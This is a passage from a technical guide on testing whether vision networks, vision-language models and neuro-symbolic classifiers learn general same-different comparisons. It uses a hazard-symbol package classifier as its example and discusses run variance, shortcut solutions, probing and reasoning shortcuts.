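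Moving the cut-off requires labelled examples of the new objects. If users of the package classifier will not have any when a new symbol arrives, they will have to keep the old cut-off, so the tester should report the accuracy with that cut-off alongside AUROC.

### Differences between training runs

The average of 97.8% in the main results is calculated from medians, and one of the five runs behind it transferred much worse than the others to all three new kinds of object. When the CLIP-trained ResNet-50 was trained on characters, two of its five runs also transferred much worse. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, these runs differed only in the order of the training images.

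The median of five runs does not change if the two lowest fall to chance level, so reporting only the median would have hidden the failure. Five runs also give a poor estimate of how often failures happen. With one failure in five, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is from below 1% to about 72%.

Small gaps between medians also deserve little weight. Tartaglini and colleagues report two medians for the transformer trained on characters and tested on photographs, 91.2% in one set of results and 99.7% in another.

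One successful run is enough to show that a kind of network can learn a general comparison. But an operator has to test the particular trained copy that will be used, and test again after retraining, even if the training recipe is unchanged. The operator can also train several copies and keep the one that transfers best to, for example, handwritten characters. The final test then needs another kind of object, because the chosen copy's score on characters is partly luck.

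### Near-identical shapes and mirror images

Puebla and Bowers dispute the claim that the CLIP-trained transformer learned a general same-different relation. They point out that Tartaglini and colleagues had tested it on only nine of their 13 sets of shapes, and that the other four were among the hardest. Puebla and Bowers trained the same kind of transformer on SVRT shapes. It fell short of high accuracy on seven of the 13 sets and averaged 72.7% over all of them, about the same as a network that was perfect on six sets and at chance on seven.

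The current version of Tartaglini and colleagues' paper includes the four missing sets, and its results largely agree with those of their critics. Their squiggle-trained transformer was perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the 13 sets. It had trouble with arrows and with a set called Lines, and it classified almost every image in the other four as "same".

The disagreement is mainly about what these failures mean. In two of the four added sets, the shapes differ only slightly. The rectangles differ in height or width, and the straight lines differ in length. Tartaglini and colleagues argue that the transformer does compare the objects, but treats them as the same whenever its internal codes are similar enough. It learned this cut-off from squiggles, which differ from each other much more than two rectangles do.

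Two measurements support this. On connected circles, a set in which each shape is a large and a small circle joined together, the average score for "same" was 4.0 when the shapes were identical and 3.2 when they were not. The network registered some difference, although both scores were far above the cut-off. The network also generalised well to all the sets in which different objects had fairly dissimilar codes, except arrows, and badly to the sets in which the codes were very similar. But the explanation does not fully account for connected squares, where the corresponding scores were 3.73 and 3.76, so the network did not distinguish "same" from "different" at all.

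A loose comparison has some advantages. All four versions of the transformer, including the one trained on squiggles, scored 80 to 90% on the rendered 3D objects, which never match pixel for pixel. But these objects are also easier to tell apart, since they include things as different as a mug and a rubber duck.

The written rule determines whether a loose comparison counts as a failure. Puebla and Bowers count two rectangles of different heights as different, while the package rule counts two flames of different sizes as the same. But different hazard symbols can look similar. The symbol for flammable goods is a flame, and the symbol for oxidisers is a flame over a circle. A package classifier with a loose comparison might treat these as the same, so the test images should include many such pairs.

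When Tartaglini and colleagues made each "different" image from an object and its own mirror image, the squiggle-trained transformer's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. It mostly answered "same", possibly because many training procedures flip pictures horizontally to create extra examples, which teaches a network to ignore the difference between an image and its mirror image. Such a network would have trouble with the Pentomino task, where some shape classes are mirror images of others. The written rule should therefore specify whether mirror images match.

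### Networks that separate the objects first

One proposed remedy is to use object-centric networks, which divide an image into objects before comparing them. The best-known method, slot attention, gives the network a fixed number of "slots" that compete to account for different parts of the image, so that each slot holds one object or the background.

Puebla and Bowers tested several such networks on four tasks based on sameness. In match-to-sample, the network must decide which of two shapes matches a third. The second task is the ordinary same-different task. The second-order task shows two pairs of shapes and asks whether both pairs have the same relation, for instance whether both contain matching shapes. In relational match-to-sample, the network must choose which of two pairs has the same relation as a third pair. Puebla and Bowers trained each network ten times on SVRT shapes. The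 table gives some of the average accuracies (%) on the 13 new kinds of shape.

| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| CLIP-trained transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Slot attention with a relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
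| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |

OCRAbs extends slot attention with a unit that measures how similar the contents of two slots are. OCRA processes an image as a series of glimpses and produces a reconstruction of it. GAMR moves its attention from place to place and stores what it finds in a memory.

Separating the objects helped most on match-to-sample, where all four object-centric networks in the table beat the ResNet-50 by at least 16 points. The advantage shrank on the same-different task and mostly disappeared on the two tasks that compare relations. Some of those low scores don't show a failure to transfer, because some networks also did poorly on the kind of shape they were trained on. On the second-order task with familiar shapes, the slot-attention network stayed at chance and OCRA reached only 75.8%. A score on new objects is therefore hard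 to interpret without the score on familiar ones.

Puebla and Bowers also estimated which pixels affected each answer. Most of the object-centric networks' answers depended mainly on the objects, while the ResNet-50's depended on the whole image. A classifier can therefore pass every background test and still compare new objects badly.

More varied training did not solve the problem. Puebla and Bowers trained the ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP-trained transformer on nine kinds of shape together and tested them on the remaining four. GAMR did best, but its accuracy still dropped markedly on the new kinds. Puebla and Bowers conclude that abstract visual reasoning was still an open challenge for neural networks in 2024. They tested seven fairly small networks and counted six of them as object-centric, including the CLIP-trained transformer.

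A newer design may do better. In *Mind the Gap*, Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024) built a system that picks out the parts of an image that differ most from their surroundings, such as corners. It processes these parts one at a time and passes their contents and locations to a transformer. They report that it generalises better to unfamiliar shapes than earlier networks, on tests that include the same 13 kinds.

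### The ESBN shortcut

The emergent symbol binding network (ESBN) appeared to have solved the problem in 2021, when its designers, Webb and colleagues, reported nearly perfect generalisation to new objects on several tasks using 100 simple icons. ESBN receives each object as a separate image, turns the image into a code, and compares that code with those in its memory.

Puebla and Bowers made two versions of the SVRT same-different task to test ESBN. In the first, each shape was in the centre of its image, so two identical shapes produced two identical images. ESBN learned this version within 20 passes through the training data and then made no errors on any of the 13 new kinds of shape. In the second version, the shapes were at random positions, and ESBN couldn't learn the task at all.

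Puebla and Bowers then looked for the cause and found that the part of ESBN that turns images into codes had not changed during training, so it had learned nothing about shapes. Only the part that uses the result of the comparison had learned. They also gave the trained network pairs of identical noise images and inverted some of the pixels in one of them. Inverting a single pixel lowered the network's estimated probability of "same" from almost 1 to almost 0.

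ESBN was therefore checking whether two whole images were identical. This shortcut works for any kind of object, as long as every object is centred and every copy is exact. That explains why ESBN passed the test with new kinds of shape.

Webb and colleagues have replied to similar criticism by saying that ESBN assumes some other system has already isolated the objects. This reply is partly convincing for exact copies, because a program that cropped and centred each shape would turn the second version of the task into the first. Cropping and centring would not help with photographs, where two pictures of the same symbol always differ by more than one pixel.

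### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are harder to test with new objects because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data. The models have probably seen hazard symbols, for example. A tester can instead draw random shapes for the test and keep them unpublished.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) lists mistakes that other researchers reported in 2024 and 2025, such as misjudging whether two circles overlap, but those reports describe the models of their time. The paper's own experiments used small models and models based on LLaVA, a 2023 design, and did not include a same-different task, so they are poor evidence about how well the strongest models of 2026 compare objects.

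A VLM that cannot describe a new object might also fail to compare it. A VLM of this kind joins a vision network to a language model through a connecting layer, which learns from images paired with text. Gideoni and colleagues removed a few concepts, including pizza and umbrellas, from the paired data for a model with seven billion parameters, although the vision network and the language model both already knew these concepts. The combined model mentioned the missing concept in 21.5% of test images that showed it, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. The experiment tested only naming, not comparison.

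They also trained 37 LLaVA models with different vision networks. The more similarly a model's vision network and language model represented things, the better it did on four tests of common VLM failures, including one that involves telling similar images apart. This similarity had almost no correlation with performance on puzzles about how two sets of shapes differ. A better match between vision and language may therefore help a model perceive objects without helping it reason about their relations.

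FGVQA questions require comparing separate photographs, so the benchmark can't replace a test within one image. For a current VLM, the tester can put two random shapes in one image, ask whether they are identical, and run the four tests in this section with equal numbers of identical and different pairs. The report should give the exact model version and the date, since an operator may replace the model within months.

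## Finding out whether perception or comparison failed

A failed test does not show whether perception or comparison went wrong. A package classifier that outputs "same" for a flame and a skull may have misidentified one of the symbols, or it may have identified both correctly and compared them incorrectly. Training on more examples of each symbol could fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

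To locate the fault, a tester can start with the easiest check and see whether the classifier recognises each object when it appears alone. The tester can then give the comparison stage the correct object labels and see whether the answer is right. If neither check explains the failure, the tester can examine the classifier's internal states while it processes a whole image.

### All-Pairs

Gülçehre and Bengio made the first two checks on the Pentomino task, and Ramapuram and Webb repeated them on All-Pairs. An All-Pairs image is "true" if all its symbols can be paired off by type, which means that every type appears an even number of times. Images in the *N*-*K* version have 2*N* symbols of up to *K* types, so a 4-4 image has eight symbols, which can be circles, lines, crosses or angles. An image with four circles, two lines and two crosses is "true", while one with three circles, three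 lines and two crosses is "false".

The symbols are easy to tell apart, since a small network trained only to name them made no errors. The rule is also easy, since a fully connected network solved the 4-4 version without difficulty when Ramapuram and Webb gave it the number of symbols of each type instead of the image. Most networks trained on the images themselves, with only a true-or-false label for each, did much worse.

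| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeNet | 0.9 | 100 | 0 |
| One expert human | – | 99.0 | – |
| Relational network | 0.6 | 86.7 | 7.8 |
| Plain convolutional network | 9.9 | 80.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 21 | 78.8 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 71.1 | 15.7 |
| VGG19 | 139 | 50.9 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 | 134 | 50.6 | 0.2 |

Apart from TypeNet, Ramapuram and Webb's own design, no network exceeded 92% in any run, even after 100 million training images. Neither illegible symbols nor a difficult rule can explain this. But both checks tested the task with newly trained networks, not the ones that failed, so they do not show which stage went wrong inside ResNet-34.

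The recognition check also has to be strict, because even a small error rate per symbol affects many images. Misreading one symbol in a "true" image makes two of the counts odd, so the image looks "false". If a network names 99% of single symbols correctly and its errors are independent, it reads all eight correctly in 92% of images. If it names 95% correctly, that falls to 66%.

Misreading symbols lowers accuracy less when the classifier compares two hazard symbols. If a package classifier named 95% of single symbols correctly, spread its errors evenly over the other five types, and compared perfectly, its balanced accuracy would be about 94%. If the actual figure is 75%, errors in reading single symbols cannot explain the whole shortfall.

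### How TypeNet adds up the evidence

TypeNet begins with ordinary convolutional layers, which turn each small region of the image into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*, *y*). It compares this list with 64 learned templates, or "types", by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In simplified form, it then adds up each template's scores over the whole image:

*T*ₖ = Σ *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*, *y*)

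Here *w*ₖ is template *k*, and the sum covers every position. If a template responded equally to every circle and to nothing else, its total would be proportional to the number of circles. The full design has two sets of templates and adds their scores together. It also calculates two more sets of totals after keeping only the highest score in each small neighbourhood. The final layers receive the totals without the positions, which is enough for All-Pairs because the label depends only on the counts. The design would be poor for a rule about which symbols are next to each other.

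The plain convolutional network in the table is TypeNet without the templates and the sum. Its final layers receive the numbers for every position separately, and its accuracy is 80.8%. It also processes the image on a coarser grid, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that combining evidence from different places was a large part of the difficulty.

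No TypeNet run reached 100% on the 7-7 version, which has 14 symbols of up to seven types. One trained copy scored 95%, and its only errors were answering "true" on some images where a cross and a three-pointed star, or a theta and a phi, were left unpaired. Crosses look like three-pointed stars, and thetas look like phis. A network that counted crosses and stars as one type would get an even total when one of each was left over. Images with either combination left unpaired made up 9.5% of the test set, so this copy was wrong on about half of them.

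The fault here is probably in perception, even though another network separated the same symbols perfectly. A separate network can show that the images contain enough information to tell the symbols apart, but the tester also has to check what the classifier itself recognises.

For the package classifier, the tester can count the errors for each pair of symbols. Errors concentrated on a few look-alike pairs suggest misreading, while errors spread evenly over all pairs suggest a problem with the comparison or the layout. This evidence is not conclusive, because a comparison stage with a loose cut-off will also confuse similar symbols that the classifier has read correctly.

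A classifier that answers only "same" or "different" can't name a symbol or accept a label. The tester can approximate the second check by replacing each photographed symbol with a clean, upright drawing of the same type. If the errors disappear, the classifier probably had trouble with worn or rotated symbols. The tester should use two different drawings of each type, because the classifier could match identical drawings by comparing pixels.

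### Replacing the picture with words

With a vision-language model, the tester can ask what each symbol is. A model that identifies an object correctly on its own may still get it wrong when a second object is present, so the tester should repeat the questions with both objects in view. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes models that confuse which colour belongs to which shape when several objects are present. In the open-weight models it covers, errors were more common for concepts with similar internal representations.

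The tester can also easily supply correct labels by writing "a red flame and a black flame" and asking whether the symbols match under the rule. An error here means that the model has misunderstood the rule, perhaps by assuming that colour counts.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, used a version of this method on puzzles that require working out a rule from several example pictures. One model described each picture separately, so that no description could contain a comparison. A model then solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a panel light up, the older model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% unaided, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone solved 93%, so its descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

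Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception. That may be too strong, since describing a picture also gives the model more text to work through before it answers. They also inspected failures by hand and assigned each to the earliest step that went wrong, which can hide later faults. In a sample of 50 puzzles with small coloured grids, descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Evidently, GPT-4o could not solve some of the puzzles it had first misread, even when it read them correctly.

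People can write the descriptions instead. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) did this for physics and geometry problems with diagrams. Given human descriptions, Gemini-2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong from the diagram, while LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had got wrong. The researchers interpret a high rate as a sign that perception was the obstacle and a low one as a sign of weak reasoning.

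A recovery rate leaves out the problems that a model gets wrong only after the change. LLaMA-4 Maverick's overall accuracy in physics was 39.2% with diagrams and 38.5% with human descriptions, so it must have lost roughly as many problems as it recovered. Human descriptions are also not always the best input, since Gemini-2.5 Flash scored 67.0% with them in geometry and 71.4% with its own descriptions. A tester should count losses as well as recoveries, and repeat the original test to see how many answers change by chance.

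Other evidence suggests that the failure comes after perception. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports that four models performed better than chance on each of four simple visual judgements, without writing out any reasoning. Its results suggest that the combined task was hard because the models had to put those judgements together. How much each fault contributes seems to depend on the task and the model, so a tester cannot assume either in advance.

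### Following a comparison through a transformer

The third check is to look inside the network. Lepori and colleagues give the most detailed example for same-different tasks. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 objects, and two objects counted as the same if both shape and colour matched. They varied the exact pixel colours at random, so a network could not succeed by comparing single pixels. Each object lay within a fixed set of patches, so they could follow it through the network.

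Lepori and colleagues also used a harder task, in which the network has to judge each of two pairs and then compare the judgements. They call this task relational match-to-sample, but Puebla and Bowers call it second-order and use "relational match-to-sample" for a task with three pairs.

A transformer passes information between patches through attention heads. This one had 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. For each head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of an object's attention went to patches outside that object, averaged over 1,000 images. In the CLIP-trained transformer, attention within objects peaked at layer 3, counting from 0, and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. On the harder task, attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5 and attention between the two pairs peaked later, which is the order in which a person might solve the task.

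Attention shows where information could have moved, but not what the information was or whether the comparison worked. A transformer trained with DINOv2 also showed two stages on the rendered 3D objects, but its accuracy on them was 48.0%, compared with 93.9% for the CLIP-trained transformer.

To find out what the early layers had extracted, Lepori and colleagues swapped one property of one object. Suppose an image shows a red star and a blue star, so the correct answer is "different". They ran the network on this image and on a second one containing a blue object. At a chosen layer, they replaced the part of the red star's code that represents colour with the same part of the blue object's code, then let the network finish. If the answer changed to "same", that part of the code held the colour and the network used it. The correct answer for the second image was also "different", so copying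 the network's overall answer could not have caused the change.

The part of the code that represents colour is hard to find, so Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions in the code to swap. Because the search rewards swaps that change the answer, it could find directions that the network does not normally use. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the second image, which did no better than chance. The proper swaps worked well for colour and shape in the early layers, but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards.

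The researchers then tested the comparison stage by giving both objects the same invented colour code. If the objects differed only in colour, this should change the network's answer from "different" to "same". It often did when the invented code was the sum of two familiar ones, and less often when it was their average. Codes made of random numbers never worked. The network had therefore learned more than a list of matching objects, but its comparison did not extend to every code. It could fail on new objects with very unfamiliar codes even if the perception stage kept them distinct.

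### Readable information and used information

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the internal states of one layer of a network to predict something, such as the colour of an object. If the probe succeeds, the information is readable at that layer, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the information and see whether the network's answer changes, as in the colour swaps.

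In the harder of their tasks, Lepori and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each pair of objects matched. The probes were almost perfect from about layer 5 to the end of the network. The researchers then took the direction in the network's internal representation that the probe associated with "different" and added it to a matching pair, to see whether the network would treat the pair as non-matching. This reliably changed the final answer at layer 5 but mostly failed at later layers, even though the judgement about each pair was still readable there. The network had perhaps already passed the result on to other patches, because objects increasingly attended to the background in those layers.

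A tester who had used only probes might have concluded that the last layers still relied on these judgements. Testers can also make the opposite mistake when a simple probe fails, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe cannot extract.

Probes on vision-language models can also succeed by using the question's wording instead of the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) checks for this by comparing probe accuracy on cases that depend on the image with accuracy on cases that do not. For questions that relate objects, accuracy was 93% on the image-dependent cases and 68% on the others, which suggests that the probe used visual information. For questions that filter objects by a property, it was 82% and 78%, so the probe may have relied mostly on the wording.

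*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) studies how models compare regions of two images and includes a control with the image missing. It also corrects for any bias towards one answer before measuring the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. Without this correction, a model biased towards "same" could appear to have a deeper fault when it only needs a different decision threshold.

### Repairing one stage at a time

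A repair aimed at one stage can fix the classifier even if that stage wasn't the faulty one. Lepori and colleagues ran a training experiment that shows why. They trained transformers from random starting values on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. They then tried adding two goals to the training.

One goal targeted perception by rewarding the network for storing shape in one half of each patch's code and colour in the other half. The second goal rewarded the network for attending first within objects, then between the objects of a pair and, on the harder task, finally between pairs.

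| Task | Added goal | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two objects | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Compare two objects | Separate codes | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Compare two objects | Ordered attention | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Compare two relations | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Compare two relations | Separate codes | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Compare two relations | Ordered attention | 50.1 | 50.1 |
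| Compare two relations | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

On the simpler task, either goal alone raised accuracy to about 94%. The attention goal covers both stages, so this result by itself doesn't distinguish between them. Lepori and colleagues also tested its parts separately. Accuracy was 91.1% when they rewarded only attention between the two objects and 88.8% when they rewarded only attention within each object. Because helping either stage improved the whole network's accuracy, the improvement doesn't show which stage was originally at fault.

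On the harder task, neither goal helped much alone, so a tester who tried only one could wrongly conclude that it targeted the wrong stage. Using both raised accuracy on familiar combinations from chance to 94.1%. Accuracy on new combinations was 77.4%, which shows that the repaired network still depended partly on the objects it had seen.

The separate-codes goal and one part of the attention goal, the reward for attention between the objects of a pair, were enough to reach 85.6% accuracy. Removing either of these two from the full set brought accuracy back to about 50%. The details may well differ for other networks, but these results suggest trying repairs together before ruling any of them out.

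### Seeing, knowing and passing information on

Vision-language models can also fail when the vision network passes its results to the language model. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made all three checks on models that read scatter plots. Some questions were about relations, such as the distance between two points.

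The researchers first asked three open-weight models to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2 was right 91% of the time on the simplest plots but only 20% on crowded ones. When given the correct coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision answered the basic questions much more accurately, so their arithmetic was not the main problem. Yet probes could read every point's position perfectly from the vision networks of all three models, though they were less accurate when applied to the language models.

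Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies in how visual information is passed to the language model. Their evidence fits this well, though the language models may also store positions in a form that simple probes read poorly. Supplying the correct coordinates also made answers worse on questions about the overall pattern in plots of 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables are correlated. A long list of coordinates can be harder to use than a picture, so a model that still fails when given correct labels may be able to reason about the relation.

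In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues turned the sequence of checks into a decision tree for questions that need outside knowledge, such as which country a building is in. They tested four open-weight models on photographs of well-known people and things, and of plants and animals. To make sure the questions needed the image, they removed every question that any model could answer from a blank white picture.

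The first step in the tree is to ask the model whether the photograph shows the correct entity, for example Mukden Palace, and then repeat the question with three wrong names of the same kind. The model passes only if it answers "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others. A model that always says "yes" never passes, and one that guesses passes one time in 16. Even a model that has an independent 95% chance of getting each answer right passes only 81% of the time, and the tree classifies the rest as recognition failures.

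If a model recognises the entity but gets the original question wrong, the next step in the tree is to repeat the question with the entity named. A correct answer means the model had learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggests it had not learned the fact. The table gives the range over the four models.

| Outcome | Well-known people and things (%) | Plants and animals (%) |
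|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the entity | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Answered only once the question named the entity | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Failed even when the question named the entity | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

Most of the failures therefore came after recognition, but the second stage of these questions is recalling a fact, so they provide little direct evidence about comparison. A tester can use the same tree for packages by first checking that the model recognises both symbols, then naming them and asking whether they match. A model that fails only when it has to work from the picture has a problem like the one in the middle row.

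Vo and colleagues call their labels operational, meaning that they record which test a model failed but do not prove the cause. A model may pass the recognition check with only a rough representation of the entity and still lack the detail the question requires. A model that names the right symbols for the wrong reasons would also pass, so correct answers to these checks need to be tested too.

They also trained probes to predict the outcome before the model answers. The probes separated recognised from unrecognised entities fairly well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for guessing. The probes were nearly useless for telling an unknown fact from one the model could not reach (0.54 compared with 0.50). When GPT-5 supplied help chosen to match the predicted fault, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, the largest part of this gain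 came from questions for which GPT-5 provided factual evidence, so the gain does little to show that the predictions were accurate.

### Models with closed internals

Many companies let customers send images to a model but not examine its parameters or internal states, so outsiders can't use probes, attention measurements or swaps. The first two checks still work because they require only the model's answers. Wang and colleagues used them on GPT-4o, and Jaiswal and colleagues used them on Gemini-2.5 Flash. Vo and colleagues also based the labels in their tree entirely on questions and answers, although all four of their models were open.

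A tester can usually show that a closed model recognises each object and applies the rule correctly to a written description, but still fails on the picture. These results rule out some explanations, but they don't show whether the visual information was passed on poorly or compared poorly. Asking the model to name both symbols before it compares them may help. If accuracy rises, the model could extract the information but did not use it reliably when it answered directly.

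A closed model's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but it may not describe how the model produced its answer. Tests on a similar open model are also only suggestive. The open models that Tartaglini and colleagues and Vo and colleagues examined have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in Lepori and colleagues' experiments, transformers of the same design differed depending on their earlier training. To diagnose the failure further, the operator needs access to the model's internal states or a supplier who will run the probes and swaps on the model in use.

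## Checking that right answers rest on the right concepts

Some classifiers, called neuro-symbolic, use a neural network to name the objects in an image and then apply a written rule to the names. In a package classifier, the network would name the two hazard symbols and the rule would output "same" when the names match. Such a classifier can get every label right even when the network gives the symbols the wrong names. This makes neuro-symbolic classifiers harder to check than they seem, since the names appear to explain every answer and other rules can reuse them.

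Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give an overview of this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, where they call the names concepts. A neural network estimates the probability of each concept, and an inference layer applies the rules to get a label. Designers usually train the whole classifier on images with labels only, since annotating every concept is expensive. In one common design, used in the DeepProbLog system, the probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply it. Training raises this sum for the correct label, and the probability can come from any combination that implies the label.

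Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, *α*(*g*) the concepts the network outputs, and *β*(*g*) the label that follows from *g* under the rules. The intended mapping is *α*(*g*) = *g*. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping for which

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, extend the definition to networks that output probabilities and show how to count the mappings that satisfy the condition. The intended mapping is always one of them, so a count of one means there are no shortcuts of this kind.

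### Relabelling the six symbols

Suppose the same network reads each hazard symbol separately, and the training images include every pair. The network gives identical symbols the same name. It must also give different symbols different names, or the classifier would wrongly output "same". The mapping from symbols to names must therefore be one-to-one, and any one-to-one mapping labels every pair correctly. There are 6! = 720 such mappings, of which 719 are unintended. In 265 of them, every symbol has the wrong name.

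Training doesn't favour the intended names, because the network's six outputs start from random values and the rule treats them all alike. The chance of getting the intended names is therefore one in 720, and more images don't change it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the two-symbol version, in which the label indicates whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the labels right.

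Gaps in the training data allow more shortcuts. If no training image shows a flame beside a skull, the network can also give both the same name, which raises the number of mappings to 1,440. These extra mappings produce wrong labels when a flame and a skull appear together.

The count is far higher if the network processes the whole image at once. It can then map each of the six matching pairs to any matching pair, and each of the 30 non-matching pairs to any non-matching pair, which allows 6⁶ × 30³⁰ mappings, or about 10⁴⁹. One of them outputs "flame, flame" for every matching pair and "flame, skull" for every other pair. A network with this mapping already classifies the symbols as matching or not, perhaps from the colour of the belt, and the rule only converts that result into a label.

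A one-to-one relabelling is harmless if the classifier only has to match symbols, because its labels stay correct on new backgrounds and in new positions. It causes errors when a second rule uses the symbols' names. If the network calls flames "skull", a rule that holds every package with a skull will hold the flammable goods and release the toxic ones. The classifier's records will also be wrong, even for packages it labelled correctly.

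### Pedestrians and red lights

The standard example of a reasoning shortcut is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that a network can confuse the two and still make the car stop correctly every time. Its explanation would be wrong, since it would report a red light when there was a pedestrian.

Suppose the same network later controls an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians in the road. The table shows what happens if the network has swapped the two concepts.

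| In the image | Network's reading | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct action | Emergency rule, actual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

All four actions are correct under the ordinary rule, but under the emergency rule the ambulance drives at a pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing.

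The swap is one of 26 possible confusions. The ordinary rule requires the network to read "neither" correctly, but it can read each of the other three situations as any of those three. This gives 3³ = 27 mappings, only one of which is intended. The intended mapping would be the only one left if one detector responded only to pedestrians and the other only to red lights, but the designer can't easily guarantee this because both detectors receive the whole street scene as input.

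### What rsbench measures

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a collection of tasks in which a classifier can get the labels right with the wrong concepts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the classifier sees two handwritten digits and must give their sum. The training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can get many of the sums right while misreading the digits. For example, if it reads both 0 and 6 as 3, it still gets the right total for 0 + 6.

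Kand-Logic is closer to a comparison task. Each input is two or more small pictures, each containing three coloured shapes. The label indicates whether the pictures follow the same pattern, such as all having three different colours or all having exactly two matching shapes. Because the rule depends only on sameness and difference, the network can rename the three colours and the three shapes in six ways each. It can also exchange the roles of colour and shape, so at least 72 mappings give correct labels.

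BDD-OIA contains 16,082 real dashcam images for training and 4,572 for testing. The classifier must use 21 yes-or-no concepts to decide which of four actions are safe (going forward, stopping, turning left or turning right). SDD-OIA replaces the photographs with rendered traffic scenes, which allowed Bortolotti and colleagues to test an emergency rule.

They score both labels and concepts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, averaged over classes. The table gives the mean scores over ten training runs.

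| Model | EvenOdd labels | EvenOdd concepts | Kand-Logic labels | Kand-Logic concepts | SDD-OIA labels | SDD-OIA concepts | SDD-OIA labels, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
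| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Logic Tensor Networks, a neuro-symbolic design, turns the rules into degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The concept bottleneck has named concepts but learns how to combine them, and it was given labels for a few concepts. The last two models have no named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from the models' internal states, and they acknowledge that this can add noise.

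DeepProbLog's result on MNIST-EvenOdd is the clearest case of right labels resting on wrong concepts, with a label score of 0.94 and a concept score of 0.06. A tester who looked only at the labels would probably approve the model. Every model did worse under the emergency rule. The ordinary network and CLIP had no written rule to replace, so their drops may have a different cause.

rsbench also reports concept collapse, which is 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of possible concepts or combinations and *p* is the number the network actually uses. High collapse suggests that the network merges concepts. But low collapse doesn't mean that the names are right. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 on Kand-Logic and a concept score of only 0.35. A package classifier that gave all six symbols wrong but different names would also have zero collapse.

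In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments on the real driving images, DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 71.4% and a concept F1 of 39.4%. For some actions, it used a single combination of concepts for every training image. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the label score to 68.2%. A designer who chose between these two versions by label score would pick the one with the much lower concept score.

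### Remedies and what they can fix

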